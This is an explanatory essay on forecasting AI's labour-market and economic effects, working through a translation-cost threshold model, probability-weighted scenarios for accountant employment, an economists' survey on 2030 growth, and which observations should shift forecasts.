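Forecasts based on present systems go out of date quickly. Someone who took Claude Fable 5's failures in July 2026 as a lasting limit would have been surprised in November, when Fable 5.2 completed 2.6 times as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Forecasters can try to avoid this by including expected improvements, but even if the models improve steadily, their effect on employment may not be steady.

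A simple model by Infante, a software engineer, shows why. A firm translates books of 5,000 sentences. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book, at $60 an hour. A machine can instead translate it at almost no cost, after which a person spends 100 hours checking the translation and then redoes the wrong sentences. The firm can also publish the machine's translation unchecked, but then each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost business. The table shows the cheapest method at different levels of machine accuracy, assuming that redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch.

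| Sentences the machine gets right | Cheapest method | Human hours per book |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | A person translates | 300 |
| 50% | A person checks and corrects | 250 |
| 75% | A person checks and corrects | 175 |
| 90% | A person checks and corrects | 130 |
| 97% | A person checks and corrects | 109 |
| 98% | The machine works alone | 0 |

Between 50% and 97% accuracy, each additional percentage point saves three hours of human work. A forecaster who extended this trend would expect the firm to need about 106 hours per book at 98%, when it actually needs none. The number of translators might even have risen before accuracy reached 98%, if lower prices had brought in enough new customers. In reality, some books are harder to translate than others and some mistakes are more serious, so the change would be less sudden than in the model. But a forecaster could still see years of mild effects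 and wrongly conclude that they would stay mild.

A forecaster who considered only the perfect translation machine would make the opposite mistake. The answer of zero hours is correct once accuracy exceeds about 97.5%, but badly wrong until then. Reaching that point can take many years. Infante notes that the self-driving car company Waymo could complete demonstration routes in 2010 but needed about another 15 years before it could remove the safety driver.

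The successor may also never arrive as a single, uniformly capable system. In autumn 2026, models were proving famous theorems but still had trouble designing a clean chart for Epoch AI. Future systems might learn on the job years before robots can rewire a building, or lawmakers might let AI prepare accounts but not certify them. Epoch AI considered one such partial successor in its article on remote work. If abilities arrive one at a time, the date a forecaster gives for a general substitute will depend on which missing abilities they are willing to overlook.

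### Combining several possible systems

Forecasters do not have to bet on one system. They can consider several, estimate the outcome under each, and weight the results by how likely each system is. For the question about accountants, the steps are as follows:

1. Fix the outcome and the date. Here, the outcome is that official statistics for 2031 show at least 20% fewer accountants and auditors than those for 2026.
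2. List the kinds of system that might be on sale by some earlier date, such as the end of 2029. The descriptions should not overlap, and together they should cover every possibility.
3. Give each kind of system a probability. The probabilities must add up to 1.
4. For each kind, estimate the chance of the outcome if that turns out to be the best system on sale.
5. Multiply each pair of numbers and add the results.

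In symbols, if S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the possible systems and O is the outcome,

P(O) = P(S₁)P(O|S₁) + P(S₂)P(O|S₂) + P(S₃)P(O|S₃)

where P(O|S₁) is the chance of the outcome given the first system.

This example uses three kinds of system. The first, improved present systems, can do more tasks than today's agents, but firms still have to redesign work around them and check much of their work. The second, a near-substitute, can do most of a computer-based job for months at a time, including the parts nobody has written down, but still needs people for some important duties. The third is the general human substitute. The numbers in the example are invented.

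| Best system on sale by the end of 2029 | Probability | Chance of the outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved present systems | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Near-substitute | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| General human substitute | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.245 |

The combined forecast is 24.5%. Considering only improved present systems, the most likely of the three, would have given 10%. The near-substitute alone would have given 30%, which is close to the combined forecast only by coincidence, and the general substitute alone would have given 60%. About 80% of the combined forecast comes from the near-substitute and the general substitute, although each is less likely than improved present systems.

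Even with a general substitute, the chance of the outcome is below 100%, because the substitute might come out only a year before the statistics and the law might still require accountants to sign the accounts. If the timing matters a lot, the forecaster can split this row into early and late arrival. For instance, if the chance of the outcome is 80% with an early arrival and 40% with a late one, and the two are equally likely, the average is 60%.

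A forecaster can also see which guesses affect the forecast most. Moving ten percentage points of probability from improved present systems to the general substitute raises the forecast by 5 points, to 29.5%. Raising the chance of the outcome under a near-substitute from 30% to 50% adds 7 points. In this example, studying how accounting firms would use a near-substitute would therefore be at least as useful as refining the date of AGI.

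How much accuracy a forecaster loses by considering only one system depends on the question. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. If 24.5% is the right probability, leaving out the successor and answering 10% adds 0.021 to the average penalty, while considering only the successor and answering 60% adds 0.126, six times as much.

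Forecasting only the most likely system can cause a large error when the question is about the size of an effect. Suppose improved present systems have a 50% probability and would raise GDP by 2%, a near-substitute has a 35% probability and would raise it by 10%, and a general substitute has a 15% probability and would raise it by 100%. The probability-weighted average is 19.5%, and 15 points of that come from the general substitute. The most likely system alone gives 2%. None of the three systems would raise GDP by 19.5%, so the forecaster should report the separate results along with the average.

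### A survey that combined three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists and several other groups for forecasts of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy both under each scenario and overall.

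| Scenario for 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly US growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47%, very close to the economists' overall forecast. This is only a rough check, because the growth figures are medians across people, and medians do not generally combine this way.

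Individual forecasters were less consistent. An overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts, and its range of uncertainty has to be wide enough to cover them all, weighted by each scenario's probability. Karger and colleagues contacted participants whose answers failed their checks and let them revise. Even so, when the researchers fitted full probability distributions to the economists' answers, 11% to 21% were inconsistent, depending on the question. Anyone using this method on their own should check their overall forecast against their scenario forecasts in the same way.

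The choice of scenario made little difference to the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Differences between scenarios accounted for only 5.1% of the total variance, and the rest came from uncertainty and disagreement within each scenario. Knowing which scenario would come true would therefore have left the economists almost as unsure about growth.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for 0.3%. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 claim that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." But each scenario combined office work, research and robotics, so two economists could have imagined different systems under the same "rapid" scenario. The researchers' reading of the written explanations suggests that this was not a large problem.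 They also suspect that participants relied too heavily on the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

Cunningham objects to the survey's long-run forecasts. The experts expected growth from 2025 to 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Yet the rapid scenario resembles his definition of AGI, and it describes 2030, which leaves another 20 years for further progress. Some people attributed the moderate forecasts to the possibility that AGI could raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that the pessimistic end of the forecasts should then have been lower in the rapid scenario, but it was generally higher. For 2030, for example, the economists' median 10th-percentile forecast was 1.2% growth with rapid progress and 1.0% overall.

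His criticism is stronger for 2050 than for 2030. The economists mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. These could easily keep growth near 3% in the first few years. They seem less likely to hold it to 3.5% in the late 2040s, the economists' median forecast, if cheap and reliable machines had been able to do most physical and cognitive work since 2030. The AI experts in the survey forecast 5.3% for the same period. A scenario for 2030 leaves mostly open which systems might exist in the 2040s, so a forecaster interested in 2050 would do better to list the possibilities.

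### When one system is enough

Considering only one system is a good shortcut when the others would barely change the answer. If the omitted systems have a combined probability w, and the chance of the outcome under any of them differs from the chance under the chosen system by at most d, the error is at most w × d. Suppose the question about accountants concerned next spring, and a near-substitute had only a 3% chance of arriving in time. With the same outcome chances as before, ignoring it would cause an error of 0.03 × 0.20, or 0.6 percentage points. A firm deciding whether to buy an agent for the coming tax season can therefore test only the agents on sale.

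The difference d can also be small when w is large. If the surveyed economists are right about growth to 2030, someone forecasting next year's tax revenue need not spend much time on the date of AGI. But the forecaster needs to be fairly confident that the economists are right, because Cunningham would put d many times higher.

Some questions are deliberately about one system. Cunningham sets aside whether AGI will arrive and asks only what would follow if it did. A government preparing a plan for mass unemployment should likewise assume a system that could cause it, even if that system is unlikely. Presenting the result as a forecast of what will happen would be a mistake.

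Governments that must choose one budget have a harder problem. Shenk warns that borrowing against an AI boom that never comes could cause a debt crisis, while preparing for modest growth could leave a country without adequate support for large numbers of displaced workers. An average forecast would hide both dangers. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' overall median for 2050 was that 58.3% of American adults would be working or looking for work, compared with about 62% today. But their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario gave about a 14% chance that the share would fall below 45%. The scenario itself had a 14% probability, so together these figures imply roughly a 2% chance of an unprecedented withdrawal from work, which the median does not show.

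### Which observations should change the forecast

An observation should change the probabilities only if it is more likely under some possible systems than others. Suppose that by the end of 2027, agents at several accounting firms improve over six months as much as newly hired accountants do, without the release of a new model. A forecaster might give this a 10% chance if the world is heading for improved present systems, 40% if it is heading for a near-substitute, and 80% if it is heading for a general substitute.

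Forecasters update the forecast by multiplying each possibility's original probability by the chance of the observation if that possibility were true, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

| Best system on sale by the end of 2029 | Before | If agents learn this well | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved present systems | 50% | 16% | 65% |
| Near-substitute | 35% | 45% | 30% |
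| General human substitute | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Forecast for accountants | 24.5% | 38% | 18% |

The forecaster should lower the forecast somewhat if the deadline passes and agents have not learned this well. People often forget to do this and keep predicting that the same breakthrough is two years away.

The next table lists observations that would be good reasons to give more probability to a near-substitute or a general one.

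| Observation | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Agents get better at a particular job over months, without a new model | Employers would no longer need a person to supply everything that comes with experience |
| Badly managed firms adopt AI as readily as well-managed ones | The system would need much less reorganisation, as a drop-in worker should |
| Firms stop checking work in which mistakes are expensive, and their losses do not rise | Agents would be reliable enough to work alone |
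| Employers replace experienced staff, and not only hire fewer juniors | AI would be doing whole jobs and not just the simpler tasks in them |
| Wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain (Shenk) | AI would be reaching work that depends on context, as well as easily checked tasks |
| Research output rises with computing power instead of the number of researchers (Shenk) | AI would be doing research that people previously had to do |
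| Long-running measures such as transistor density and crop yields improve faster than before (Cunningham) | AI would be improving technology outside software |
| Robots do unfamiliar repairs in ordinary buildings at a competitive cost | The system would no longer be limited to work on a computer |

Most of these signs could have other causes, so a forecaster should look for several together. A shortage of nurses could narrow wage gaps, for example, and a firm might stop checking its agents' work out of carelessness. The effects on research may also take years to appear. In May, Shenk saw no clear change in patents per researcher or drug approval times, but AI's contribution to mathematics has grown greatly since then. Progress in mathematics alone would be weak evidence of a general substitute, because a computer can check a proof.

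Other news deserves less weight than it usually gets. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is weak evidence, since the company may be using an easy definition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. They question how good those people's evidence was if one product could change their opinion of AI's whole trajectory. A single impressive release also deserves little weight, particularly if some of the improvement came from a longer time limit or a larger budget.

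A new kind of ability is a good reason to change one's mind about AI. The economist Alex Imas was fairly sceptical about language models until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. He then began to consider AI a possible "industrial revolution-scale event". The new method greatly increased the range of problems that models could solve, so it was also evidence about what later models might do.

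Low adoption today should hardly change the probabilities, because few firms in most sectors would be using AI in 2026 whether a general substitute was four years away or forty. Shenk similarly argues that people who predict explosive growth are making claims about where AI is heading, not about its effects in 2026. Low adoption would be much stronger evidence if a near-substitute had been on sale for three years and most accounting firms still did not use it.

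In that case, it would mainly change the estimated effect of the system. Other observations also belong in the "chance of the outcome" column instead of the "probability" column. If Congress required a licensed accountant to prepare every company's accounts, a general substitute would be about as likely to arrive as before, but its chance of reducing the number of accountants by a fifth might fall from 60% to 20%. The forecast would then drop from 24.5% to 18.5%, even though the forecaster expects the same abilities from AI.
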